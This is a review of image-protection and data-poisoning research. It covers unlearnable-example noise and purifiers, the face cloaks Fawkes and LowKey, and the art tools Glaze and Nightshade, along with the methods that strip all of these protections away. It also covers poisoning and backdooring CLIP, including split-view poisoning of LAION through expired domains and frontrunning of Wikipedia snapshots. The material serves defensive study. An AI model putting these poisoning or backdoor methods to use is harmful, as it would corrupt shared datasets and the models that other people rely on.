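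AVATAR, which Dolatabadi and colleagues introduced in 2023, purifies protected images with a diffusion model. LUE, from the same year, guides the diffusion model with additional information. When Meerza and colleagues tested LUE on CIFAR-10, networks trained on the purified images reached 90.3% accuracy for error-minimising noise, 89.6% for robust noise and 89.3% for stable noise, compared with 91.2% when the original images were clean. Purification thus removed almost all the protection, including protection designed to withstand adversarial training. It needs a diffusion model that suits the images, which is a greater obstacle for medical scans than for everyday photographs.

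*BridgePure* (2024) considers a trainer who has some pairs of images before and after protection. If the protection tool is public, the trainer can make these pairs by running their own photographs through it. The trainer then fits a diffusion model that maps protected images back to the originals, and applies it to other people's protected images. General purifiers rely on the noise being unlike anything in clean pictures, but this model learns from examples what the particular tool does, so subtler or less noise-like changes do not necessarily protect images better. The method works only for tools and kinds of pictures similar to those in the pairs.

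### Changing the content instead of the pixels

*DiffUE* is a recent response from protectors. Meerza and colleagues reasoned that noise added to pixels will always be vulnerable to methods that clean pixels, so they slightly alter the image's content instead. They use a diffusion autoencoder, a model that encodes an image as 512 numbers describing its overall content and a separate code for fine detail, and can rebuild the image from the two. The protector adjusts the 512 numbers to minimise a surrogate model's loss, as in error-minimising noise, and releases the rebuilt image. The changes look like small shifts in lighting or tone.

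With ordinary training, accuracy on CIFAR-10 images protected in this way was 10.8%. The table gives the researchers' results for trainers who take countermeasures.

| Protection | Adversarial training (4/255) | Greyscale | JPEG | UEraser | Purification (LUE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 77.0% | 83.2% | 45.2% | 90.2% | 90.3% |
| Robust error-minimising | 64.6% | 63.9% | 38.1% | 87.4% | 89.6% |
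| Stable error-minimising | 46.9% | 34.2% | 32.9% | 81.6% | 89.3% |
| DiffUE | 17.1% | 14.0% | 17.2% | 14.2% | 34.0% |

In a study with 56 photographers, artists and social media creators, participants rated images protected by the new method 4.65 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.90 for the originals and 3.76 or less for those protected by the three older methods.

However, the tests leave out the countermeasures most likely to work. They included adversarial training only up to a radius of 4/255, although robust noise had failed at 8/255. They also didn't include a trainer who has pairs of original and protected images, the situation *BridgePure* describes.

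The size of the changes is also uncertain. Meerza and colleagues chose settings that should change pixel values by at most 4/255, half the limit for the older methods. But their peak signal-to-noise ratio on ImageNet, a measure of image quality, was 32.9 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 5.8/255. The scores for the older methods are also too low for their stated limit, so the measurement may be wrong. Until other groups have attacked the method, its lead over pixel noise is promising but provisional. If someone defeats it, the protection on images already released can't be improved.

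### Guarantees and measures

All the results so far come from particular training runs, and a low accuracy in one run doesn't rule out a higher one in the next. Wang, Xue and colleagues tried to provide a guarantee in 2025. Meerza and colleagues describe that work as a certification framework and a set of images made to be provably unlearnable. The certificate gives an upper limit, with a stated probability, on the clean test accuracy of networks whose parameters are close to those of a surrogate the protector trained. It doesn't cover networks far from the surrogate, which a trainer may well produce by purifying the images or using adversarial training.

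Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, argued that low test accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. A protector rarely knows what the trainer will use the images for. The researchers trained networks on Taskonomy, a dataset in which each image serves several tasks, such as recognising the type of scene, estimating depth and dividing the picture into regions. Existing protective noise barely harmed these networks. A pattern that reveals the class label doesn't help a network estimate the distance to a wall, so the network still has to learn from the picture.

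They proposed measuring how much of the network takes part in learning. For the parameters θ_l of each layer, they compute

max over ‖v‖ ≤ ε of |L(θ_l + v) − L(θ_l)|,

the largest change in the training loss that a small change v to those parameters can cause. Parameters with a high value count as learnable. The "unlearnable distance" is the average number of learnable parameters when training on protected images, divided by the number when training on clean ones. A value near 0 suggests that the network learned little.

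Ye and colleagues found similar test accuracies on CIFAR-10 for error-minimising and error-maximising noise (26.5% and 29.9%) but very different distances (0.19 and 1.64). They conclude that error-maximising noise misleads the network without stopping it from learning. This agrees with the last-layer results, where error-maximising noise gave the highest accuracy, slightly ahead of random class-wise patterns.

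Other results make the measure hard to trust. Adversarial training and UEraser restore most of the accuracy on images with error-minimising noise, so the distance should rise when a trainer uses them, but it fell from 0.19 to 0.12 and 0.13. On 100 ImageNet classes, five of the six kinds of noise had distances above 1, which would mean that the networks learned more from the protected images than from clean ones, yet none of these networks exceeded 5% accuracy. Fitting a new last layer with clean images is a cruder test, but its result is easier to interpret because it is the accuracy a trainer could get from the features.

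## Tools for faces and artwork in public use, 2020–2026

Some researchers tested protective noise on standard datasets, and others released free software that people could run on their own photographs and artwork before posting them. The first tools aimed to stop face recognition systems from identifying people, and later ones aimed to stop image generators from copying artists' styles. People downloaded them millions of times, but researchers have since found ways to bypass all the best-known ones.

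### How Fawkes moves a face

Many face recognition systems use a fixed, pretrained network to turn each photograph of a face into an embedding. The operator stores the embeddings of labelled photographs, for example from social media profiles, in a collection called the gallery. To identify someone in a new photograph, the system finds the closest embedding in the gallery and returns the name attached to it.

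Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, proposed small changes, called cloaks, that put a user's name in the wrong part of this embedding space. The software picks another person whose photographs have embeddings far from the user's. It pairs each of the user's photographs x with a photograph x_T of that person, then searches for the cloak δ that minimises

Dist(Φ(x_T), Φ(x + δ)), with |δ| < 0.007.

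Here Φ(x) is the embedding of x, Dist is the distance between two embeddings, and |δ| measures how different the cloaked photograph looks from the original.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with the user's real face at (0, 0), the cloaked photographs at (10, 0) and a stranger at (3, 1). A security camera picture of the user lands near (0, 0), which is 10 away from the cloaked photographs and about 3.2 from the stranger, so the system returns the stranger's name. But if the gallery also had one uncloaked photograph of the user, at (0.5, 0), that would be the closest match and the system would return the user's name.

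A cloak can work without any network training on the cloaked photographs. In that case, it is an adversarial example against an existing network, unlike the noise in unlearnable examples, which a new network learns as a shortcut. A cloak can also become a shortcut if the operator trains a classifier on the gallery.

### What the developers measured

Fawkes prevented recognition every time when the user and the operator used the same network. Cloaks made with one ordinary network worked less well against another, so Shan and colleagues made them with adversarially trained networks instead. The protection rate was then at least 95% for every combination of networks they tried.

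The researchers also tested three commercial services with 82 photographs of one of them, putting 50 in the gallery and using the other 32 for testing. Ordinary cloaks prevented recognition in all the test photographs on Microsoft's service, 34% on Amazon's and none on Face++, a Chinese service. Cloaks from adversarially trained networks prevented recognition in every test photograph on all three services.

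Protection fell below 39% when more than 15% of a user's photographs in the training data were uncloaked. Shan and colleagues suggested that users open a second account under another name and fill it with pictures whose embeddings resemble the user's real face. This kept protection above 87% as long as less than 31% of the user's photographs were uncloaked, but it is a lot of work for someone who only wants to share personal photographs.

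Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, criticised the small scale of the Fawkes tests and introduced another tool. LowKey moves a photograph's embedding as far as it can from the original, without aiming at another person's, while limiting the visible change. It does this against four networks at once to improve the chance of fooling an unknown network. It also maximises the distance for a blurred copy of the altered photograph, which favours smooth changes that an operator can't easily blur away.

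The researchers protected 100 of the 530 celebrities in FaceScrub, a standard dataset. For the Amazon test, they also added a million photographs of other people to the gallery. The table shows how often each service identified the protected people in new photographs.

| Service and test | Unprotected | Fawkes | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, closest match | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, among 50 closest | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
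| Microsoft, closest match | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

The second row matters because police may want a list of possible suspects instead of a single name. Fawkes made almost no difference in that row, even at its highest setting. The contrast with its developers' perfect scores shows that a test on one person's photographs can establish little.

### The disadvantage of committing first

Shan and colleagues expected cloaks to improve along with face recognition, but Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argued in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that better cloaks can't protect photographs an operator has already copied. The user can't change the perturbation on those copies, while the operator can keep them and try new networks on them for years. If a new network resists the cloaks of 2020, the operator can match people against their 2020 photographs and ignore everything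 they posted later. A cloak therefore has to work against every network that anyone develops while the face stays recognisable.

The operator can also adapt to a tool more easily than its users can respond. The operator can run a public tool on its own pictures and study the results, but users normally can't access the operator's network to check whether their cloaks work.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran photographs of 265 celebrities through the cloaking tools, then trained a network to give the cloaked and original versions of each photograph the same name. Before this training, the system misidentified protected users in 55–77% of new photographs, compared with 8% for unprotected users. Afterwards, it misidentified them no more often than anyone else. The extra training took only 500 steps of 32 photographs each.

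A detector trained on photographs of 25 people found 99.8% of the cloaked photographs of other people, and 99.8% of the photographs it flagged were cloaked. An operator could use such a detector to discard cloaked photographs and keep any uncloaked ones. But a detector trained on one cloaking tool sometimes misses photographs cloaked with another. One trained on photographs cloaked with Fawkes also worked on LowKey, but one trained on LowKey found only 43.9% of Fawkes photographs.

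An operator may defeat cloaks by switching networks, even without taking specific measures against them. The original Fawkes had a substantial effect only on the network it targeted. Version 1.0, from April 2021, caused errors on every test photograph with its own target network but failed against a newer network, MagFace. When each version had cloaked half of a user's photographs, even version 1.0's target network made errors only 6% of the time, because it could still recognize the user from the photographs cloaked by the original version. LowKey worked against MagFace, but a CLIP model adapted to faces misidentified LowKey users in only 16% of photographs.

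These results are limited evidence about future networks, because the tools failed against networks that already existed. MagFace came out a month before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP in the same month as LowKey. A separate experiment tested the effect of time more directly by altering ImageNet pictures to fool four networks available in 2015, then trying them on later ones. A network from December 2015 classified 8% of the altered pictures correctly, compared with 76% of the originals. For a network from October 2020, the figures were 57% and 83%, so the perturbations were much less effective against it but still reduced its accuracy.

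### How far the argument reaches

The argument is strongest for faces because they change slowly and most people already had uncloaked photographs online before these tools existed. An operator could use only those older pictures, so even a perfect cloak would not protect these people. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need laws against invasive face recognition, and warn that the tools could leave some users worse off by encouraging them to post photographs they would otherwise keep private.

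The argument shows only that the protector can't respond if a perturbation fails, not that every perturbation eventually will. The argument matters less when the threat is short-lived. Someone hiding from a stalker this month may benefit from a cloak that stops working next year, provided the stalker uses a service that the cloak still fools. The order of moves reverses when people alter their appearance in front of a camera, for instance with specially printed glasses, because the operator has already chosen a network and the wearer can adapt to it.

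Another reply is that protection can make recognition more work for the operator even if it doesn't stop it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in their August 2026 survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, recommend measuring the extra data, computation and other effort that a protection imposes instead of promising absolute prevention. By that measure, Fawkes and LowKey do poorly, because an operator needs to train a resistant network only once per tool and can then use it on every user's photographs. The extra effort per person therefore shrinks as more people adopt the tool. Secret random settings for each user might prevent this, but Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe designing such a tool as an open problem, and the operator could still wait for a better network.

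### Style cloaks and poisoned concepts

Glaze and Nightshade, the best-known tools for artists, target image generators, not classifiers. They come from the same University of Chicago group as Fawkes and, like Fawkes, alter images to shift their embeddings.

Glaze is software for artists who worry that someone will train an image generator on their work to imitate their style. It first repaints an artwork in a very different style, such as turning a charcoal drawing into an oil painting. It then searches for a small perturbation to the original that brings its embedding close to the repainted version's. People still see a charcoal drawing, but a generator trained on the altered work should learn the wrong style.

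Nightshade goes further and tries to damage what a generator learns about a whole concept. A poisoned picture might look like a dog and be captioned "dog" but have an embedding close to a cat's. This resembles the feature collision in *Poison Frogs*, which targets a single photograph rather than a concept. If enough of these pictures enter the training data, people who ask the generator for a dog get something else.

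The attack needs few pictures because most concepts have few examples in the training data. *Nightshade* (2023) notes that generators train on billions of pictures, but typically only thousands for any one concept. If a concept has 5,000 pictures, 100 poisoned ones make up 2% of them. In the developers' tests, fewer than 100 poisoned pictures were enough to control what SDXL, then the newest version of the generator Stable Diffusion, produced for one prompt.

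Protection also depends on predicting how someone will use the picture. *Copyright Protection in Generative AI* (2024) reports that perturbations designed against image-editing generators usually fail against textual inversion, which teaches a generator a new concept from a few examples.

### Removing the protection

Hönig and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* that simple processing weakens style protection. One of their methods, noisy upscaling, adds random noise to a protected picture and then uses an AI upscaler to produce a clean version. Purification of protected classifier data works in much the same way.

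Glaze 2.0 came out after the user study had ended, so the researchers repeated some of the experiments on work by the cartoon artist nulevoy, with permission. The Glaze team had said the update particularly improved protection for smooth styles such as cartoons. The new version changed the pictures more visibly but protected them no better against noisy upscaling, though the researchers tested it on only one artist's work.

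The Glaze team has answered several attacks. *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023) addresses a method that searches for a similar-looking picture that a generator can encode and rebuild consistently. Its developers had shared their code with the Glaze team before publishing. After the work on noisy upscaling, the team released Glaze 2.1. According to *GLEAN* (2024), the team claimed that this version better resisted attacks that add noise or lose information, and pointed out that such attacks also reduce picture quality. The objection is reasonable because someone copying a style wants good pictures to learn from. But GLEAN's developers trained their own removal method on pictures protected with version 2.1 and reported promising results.

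Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, exploited public access to the tools, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had with faces. They ran pictures through the tools and trained a network on the results to recognise the perturbations. It detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and wrongly flagged no clean ones. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that the network removes a perturbation by estimating it and subtracting the estimate from the picture. Foerster and colleagues report that this effectively removed Nightshade's poison, and that one network could recognise perturbations from several tools.

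Removing Nightshade from a picture is worse for the artist than detecting it, because the company can then train on the picture as if it had never been protected. If the company only detects Nightshade and leaves the picture out of its training data, an artist who never wanted it there gets what they wanted. The artist still loses bargaining power, since the company can easily avoid the damage without asking permission.

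By 2026, removing protection from images no longer required a specialised network. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected pictures to ordinary image generators with prompts such as "Denoise this image". This defeated six kinds of protection, including watermarks and Mist, a tool similar in purpose to Glaze. In four comparisons, it also did better than purpose-built removal methods, including LightShed. Participants in a user study of Mist found the cleaned pictures to be of high quality and true to the original style, so the Glaze team's objection about quality may not apply to newer removal methods.

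Pleimling and colleagues reported the best of eight prompt settings in each test, which somewhat overstates what a person would get on the first try. Still, larger and newer generators removed protection better, although nobody had built them for that purpose. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had warned about this kind of progress. Pleimling and colleagues also tried to make perturbations that could withstand their method by including the generator in the optimisation, but this failed for both kinds of protection they tried it on.

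### Tests against opponents who don't adapt

Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had tested most protections mainly against opponents who did nothing to counter them or took only routine steps such as compression. Of the 15 training protections against image generators they list, they rate 11 as non-adaptive, including Glaze and Nightshade. Only Glaze and one other had what they call external evaluation, such as tests on commercial services or with human users. They argue that tests against a fixed opponent make every protection look more effective than it is, because a real opponent has the image and can try as many times as they like.

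Shan and colleagues tested Fawkes cloaks against blurring, added noise and JPEG compression, none of which defeated the cloaks without also harming recognition in general. An unusually robust network reduced protection to 64%, but making the cloak more visible restored it to 100%. They did not test an operator who trains on the tool's own output, the approach that later defeated Fawkes. They acknowledged that Fawkes was not future-proof and described it as a first step.

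### Downloads

The Fawkes team reported more than 500,000 downloads by April 2021. The LightShed project's website lists over 8.8 million downloads for Glaze and Nightshade combined, a figure taken from an April 2025 Forbes article. The University of Cambridge puts the total at almost nine million. Glaze's website now offers version 2.2, which supports newer graphics cards.

Download counts don't show how many people use the tools, since one person may download several versions and never protect a picture. They are an even poorer guide to the share of pictures on the web that are protected. If each of the 8.8 million downloads had led to one protected picture, those pictures would make up about 0.18% of a dataset of 5 billion. That could still affect what a generator learns about a rare concept or a single artist, but it would barely change the generator's general abilities.

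### Is poisoning a legitimate protest?

By 2026, the argument for data poisoning had spread well beyond artists protecting their own pictures. In August, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a growing online movement whose members want to feed AI models false or corrupted material until people stop trusting the models. The article treats this as both a protest and a real security concern, and warns of collateral damage.

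The case for tools like Nightshade starts with consent. Artists alter their own pictures, which still look normal to people, and a company can avoid the poison by not training on them without permission. Mindgard's *Nightshade Data Poisoning* reports that Ben Zhao, one of the developers, told an interviewer that Nightshade was not a weapon for killing AI companies. He presented it as a stronger way for owners to push back than writing to Congress. The law also gives artists limited protection, because copyright covers particular works but not an artist's style, and lawsuits usually come after a company has used the pictures.

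The argument against poisoning images is that it harms more than the company that scraped them. If a generator learns the wrong idea of "dog", everyone who uses it gets worse pictures, including people who had no say in how it was trained. Poisoned images can also end up in datasets that academic researchers share. Critics can also point to other remedies, such as the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to respect copyright reservations that software can read.

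These objections apply much less to Fawkes and Glaze, which mainly affect what a system learns about the person who uses them, though Fawkes's developers acknowledged that criminals could use it to avoid identification. The objections apply most strongly to spreading false information, where the people doing it aren't protecting any work of their own. Nightshade falls between these cases. Because anyone can download it, a developer who detects its pattern doesn't know whether the person who applied it owned the picture or was an attacker poisoning a web dataset.

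## Poisoning datasets collected from the web, 2021–2026

Anyone who can post a captioned picture can try to poison a model that trains on web data. In 2021, Carlini and Terzis found that three pictures were sometimes enough to mislead a CLIP model. With a larger team, they later showed that an attacker could get pictures into well-known datasets by buying expired domain names, in some cases for $60.

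### Targeted poisoning of CLIP

Carlini and Terzis's targeted attack pairs copies of one photograph with captions about the wrong class. To find these captions, they searched the dataset for ones that contained the class name, such as "basketball". Most fitted the class, but some were misleading, such as one about a hoop with no net. They also tried the 80 sentence templates that CLIP uses for zero-shot classification.

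The attacker has to pair the photograph with varied captions. Training can match a poisoned pair by moving the photograph's embedding towards the caption's, which is what the attacker wants, or by moving the caption's embedding towards the photograph's. If the same photograph appears with many captions, moving its embedding is simpler than moving all the captions' embeddings.

Carlini and Terzis attacked models trained on the 3 million image-caption pairs in Conceptual Captions and on 15 million pairs from YFCC, another collection of captioned web photographs. They picked random target photographs and one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes for each, then trained 32 models to measure how often the attack worked. It succeeded 40% of the time with three poisoned pairs in Conceptual Captions and 20% of the time with 15 in the YFCC set.

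Carlini and Terzis report that earlier clean-label backdoor attacks on supervised classifiers needed to poison about 1% of the training data on average. Comparing that figure with their results for CLIP exaggerates how fragile CLIP is, because the attackers had different powers. Carlini and Terzis's attacker puts the target photograph into the training data with wrong captions, which someone using Poison Frogs or gradient matching can't do with wrong labels, so the model only has to memorise a few wrong captions.

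In a hand-labelled dataset, a reviewer would probably notice a photograph of a dog labelled "basketball". For web data, curators run only automatic cleaning, such as removing duplicate pictures. Carlini and Terzis point out that this cleaning is meant to remove obvious noise, and that an attacker can evade it by adding a little random noise to each copy of a picture. *TraceGuard* (2026) likewise treats selecting good training pairs and finding malicious ones as different problems, since a poisoned pair can look plausible.

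### Backdoors in CLIP

To plant a backdoor, Carlini and Terzis put a checkerboard patch on many different pictures and gave them captions from the target class. The patch covered 16 by 16 pixels of a 224 by 224 picture, about 0.5% of the area. With 300 such pictures in Conceptual Captions, 0.01% of the dataset, the attack success rate was 50%.

These tests took about 10,000 hours of GPU time, so the researchers used a measure that needed less computation for the rest. The embeddings of two unrelated pictures normally have a cosine similarity of about 0.1. In a backdoored model, adding the patch to both pictures raised this to 0.78, because the model encoded the patch as the main content of each picture. The researchers measured the strength of a backdoor by how far this similarity rose above the normal range.

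A patch of 2 by 2 pixels had no effect, but one of 4 by 4 was enough. The best placement unexpectedly depended on the number of poisoned pictures. With 75, the backdoor worked only if the patch was always in the same corner. Random positions worked much better with more than about 300, and the attacker could then put the patch anywhere on a test picture.

Larger models were easier to backdoor. The attack never worked on a model with 1 million parameters, sometimes worked on one with 5 million, and always worked on one with 30 million. Current CLIP models are even larger, but these experiments don't show whether the trend continues at that size.

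Carlini and Terzis focused on the image encoder. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (2022), using image search as the test case, found that poisoning was also effective against the text encoder.

### Datasets made of links

An attacker who posts pictures at random can't know which pages a curator will collect. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, avoided this problem by attacking datasets that curators had already published.

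LAION-5B's curators publish a list of about 5 billion web addresses with captions, because the pictures would take up several hundred terabytes and sharing copies raises privacy and copyright problems. Anyone training a model on the dataset must download the pictures separately. The picture at an address can change after the list is published, so the download may contain something quite different from what the curators saw. An attack that exploits this difference is called split-view poisoning.

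The attacker can replace a website's pictures by buying its expired domain name, which is easier than breaking into the site. Owners rent domain names for a limited period, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name. The new owner controls what every address on that domain returns, including any that a dataset lists.

In May and August 2022, Carlini and colleagues used two data centres to look up every domain in ten datasets. They counted a domain as expired if none of the four lookups found a record of it. They then ranked the domains on sale by pictures per dollar and calculated what share of the pictures in each dataset an attacker could control for $1,000. The shares range from 0.02% to 0.79% in the text of the study, and from at least 0.01% to 0.61% in a revised table with figures for 2023. For LAION-400M and COYO-700M, $60 would have bought control of 0.01%.

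The table below uses the revised figures for seven of the datasets. The last column multiplies each dataset's size by the share for sale.

| Dataset | Released | Pictures listed | On expired domains | For sale for $1,000 | Number of pictures for sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 |
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
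| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 200,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 230,000 |

A larger share of the domains in older datasets has expired, but $1,000 buys control of far more pictures in the newer ones because they are so large. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on the day it came out and found that $1,000 would already buy domains hosting 0.1% of its pictures. Its curators had spent nearly a year collecting the URLs, so some of the domains had expired before they published the dataset.

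The attack affects only people who download the dataset after the attacker has bought the domains. To find out how many people were still downloading the datasets, the researchers bought six domains from each one and logged the requests they received. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if the visitor requested at least 90% of that dataset's pictures on the purchased domains and made few other requests there. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they returned a "not found" message each time. In the slides for his talk, *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, Carlini wrote that anyone who had recently downloaded these datasets had trusted him not to poison them.

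### Attacking without control of the captions

An attacker who buys an expired domain can change its pictures but not their captions, because the captions are in the published list. Carlini and Terzis had assumed that the attacker controls both. To attack a class, the attacker therefore has to find domains for sale whose pictures already have captions about that class, and replace those pictures with the target photograph.

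Carlini and colleagues tested this on LAION-400M, replacing pictures only in their own copy. They chose ten ImageNet classes that were each named in at least 1,000 captions on cheap domains. For each class, they replaced 1,000 of the captioned pictures with one unrelated photograph, so the same photograph of something other than an apple appeared with 1,000 captions that mentioned apples. They also chose ten harmless photographs and gave them captions from pairs that LAION had marked as unsafe, to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion block them. The domains for each group of ten attacks would have cost no more than $1,000.

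They trained one CLIP model on the poisoned dataset. It gave the attacker's label to six of the ten photographs in the first group, and the safety filter blocked nine of the ten in the second. Each attack used about 0.00025% of the dataset. With one model and ten targets per group, the true success rates could be quite different from 60% and 90%, but the experiment shows that an attacker can succeed without writing captions, on a dataset more than 100 times the size of Conceptual Captions.

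The fixed captions still limit which targets the attacker can choose. Common objects such as apples appear in many captions on cheap domains, but a rare plant or a private person's name may appear in none. Carlini and colleagues tested only targeted attacks in this setting. A backdoor should also be possible, since Carlini and Terzis took their backdoor captions from the dataset, but the attacker would need enough suitable captions on domains that are for sale.

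### Timing attacks on snapshots

Other datasets come from periodic copies of a website. Wikipedia publishes such snapshots, which are used mainly for text, though some image datasets also list many pictures from its articles. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot preserves whatever is on the page when the copying program reaches it. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker makes a harmful edit just before the program copies the page.

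The program copied articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when it would copy each article to within about half an hour. From past edits, they estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of the English Wikipedia, though blocks on suspicious accounts would make this hard in practice. They recommended copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back long enough for trusted editors to correct it.

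### Integrity hashes

The standard remedy for split-view poisoning is to check each downloaded picture against a cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing even one pixel produces an unrelated string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same string. The curator publishes the hash h = H(x) of each picture x next to its address. The trainer calculates H(x′) for the downloaded picture x′ and discards the picture if the result isn't h.

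Checking each picture against its original hash catches every swapped picture, but it also rejects any that a website has resized, cropped or saved again at a different quality. Carlini and colleagues compared the original files from a 2018 download of Conceptual Captions with what the same addresses returned in 2023. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A trainer who insisted on a match would lose 1.8 million available pictures, most of them probably harmless.

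Perceptual hashes are more tolerant because they are designed to stay the same when a picture changes only slightly. COYO-700M came with such hashes. However, they offer little protection against an attacker who knows about them, because the attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its hash matches the original's.

After the researchers contacted the curators, six of the ten datasets began to publish SHA-256 hashes: Conceptual Captions, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made 77% of the requests to their domains.

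The hash check in *img2dataset* is off by default. The documentation recommends it to people who want to be "extra safe" and warns that some of the rejected images are still good. Carlini and colleagues report that LAION-400M's curators also made the hashes optional because checking them rejects some good images, and many users would rather have a more accurate model than a more secure one. The publication of hashes therefore doesn't show how many trainers use them.

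The study's peer reviewers objected that the attack works only where ordinary integrity protection is missing and so reveals no new weakness. The researchers replied that practically every large dataset of the previous decade lacked this protection. They compared the attack to well-known software flaws that have perfect remedies but remain dangerous because programmers don't always apply them. Their reply is convincing about the practical risk, though they conceded that the attack involves no new security principle.

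Hashes also can't help if an attacker posted the poison before the curator made the list, because they only show that the trainer received the same picture the curator indexed. To defend against this, Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, but they leave the details to later work.

### What later datasets do

Three large web datasets released after the first version of the study still had no hashes. They include MMC4 and OBELISC, which combine pictures with longer texts. *DataComp* (2023) introduced a much larger list, with up to 12.8 billion picture-caption pairs, for a competition in selecting good training data. Participants are instructed to download the pictures from their original addresses with img2dataset. The instructions don't mention a hash check, though the download script could include one.

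DataComp also supplies a precomputed score for each pair that measures how well the picture matches its caption. Many participants use these scores to filter the data. If an attacker later swapped a picture, the pair would keep its old score, so the filter would not detect the swap. To detect it, a trainer would have to recalculate the scores from the downloaded pictures.

LAION (2024) says it calculated hashes for its original dataset in early 2023 in response to Carlini and colleagues' work. In August 2024, it released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version with 5.5 billion pairs. According to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*, the new dataset gives a hash of each picture along with its address. Child protection organisations keep lists of hashes of known abuse images, and by comparing these lists with its own hashes, LAION found and removed 2,236 suspect links without anyone having to open the pictures.

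LAION names the hash functions as MD5 and SHA1, both older and weaker than the SHA-256 that Carlini and colleagues recommended. An attacker who designs two different files can give them the same MD5 hash. They could prepare a harmless picture and a poisoned one this way, post the harmless one, and swap them after the curator has recorded the hash. This doesn't help someone who buys an expired domain, because they would have to match the hash of a picture that already exists.

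Small datasets can avoid most of these difficulties by distributing the pictures themselves. *ScatSpotter* (2024), a dataset of photographs for detecting dog droppings, identifies each version by a hash of its contents, so any change produces a new identifier. The main stated purpose is reproducibility, since researchers can use the hash to check that they have the same data as a published study.

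Another approach is for publishers to vouch for their own pictures. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021) proposes that a publisher attach a signed record to each picture, with a hash that ties the record to the file, and log the record in a public ledger. A publisher could also sign a resized version, so that a harmless change like resizing would not make the picture fail the check. But most pictures on the web have no such record, and a signature shows only who published a picture, so an attacker can sign poisoned ones.

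### The search for real attacks

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used split-view poisoning by searching for domains that had changed owners since the dataset came out and now returned different pictures. They found one among the domains in Conceptual Captions with more than ten pictures. A domain reseller had bought it, and it returned an advertisement in place of every picture.

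LAION-400M was harder to check because its curators had kept only the CLIP embeddings of the original pictures. By August 2022, 183 million of its pictures had changed enough to alter the embedding noticeably. The researchers examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed pictures. Many of the domains still had the same owner or were for sale, and none looked malicious.

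This is fairly good evidence against a large attack through purchased domains up to August 2022. It is much weaker evidence against a small one, because the search skipped domains with ten or fewer pictures, and three were sometimes enough for a targeted attack on Conceptual Captions. The search also could not find poison that was present from the start, or pictures that an attacker had changed on a website without buying the domain.

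Other researchers have had to assume that their copies are clean. *CleanCLIP*, for example, uses a January 2022 version of Conceptual Captions as its unpoisoned starting point, while acknowledging that poisoning such a dataset is practical. People have presumably posted many pictures altered with Nightshade, but that doesn't show that dataset curators collected them or that training on them changed a model. Carlini notes in his slides that there are "almost no" real attacks despite about 6,000 papers on adversarial machine learning, and suggests that researchers had studied the possible damage more than whether anyone could carry out an attack.

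### The number of poisoned pictures or their share?

Planting a backdoor might require poisoning a fixed share of a dataset or a fixed number of images. If the number is fixed, larger datasets are easier to attack because they offer more places to insert those images.

Carlini and Terzis tested this by keeping the number of poisoned pictures fixed while shrinking Conceptual Captions. With 300 poisoned pictures, the backdoor was about as strong in a dataset of 3 million pairs as in one of 50,000. With 75, it was equally strong up to 1 million pairs, but weaker at 2 and 3 million. They concluded that once there are enough poisoned pictures, the dataset can grow without weakening the attack.

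The same results are also consistent with the backdoor needing a minimum share of poisoned pictures. Poisoned pictures made up at least 0.0075% of the data (75 in 1 million) in every case where the backdoor kept its full strength, compared with less than 0.004% in both cases where it weakened. If only the number of poisoned pictures mattered, 75 should have worked equally well at every dataset size. The targeted attacks also suggest that the number alone doesn't determine success, since 15 pictures in 15 million succeeded less often than three in 3 million. However, the two datasets differ in other ways, and 32 models leave a wide margin of error.

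The attack on LAION-400M doesn't show how few poisoned pictures are enough, because the researchers tried only one number, 1,000. The attack might have worked with ten, or it might have needed hundreds.

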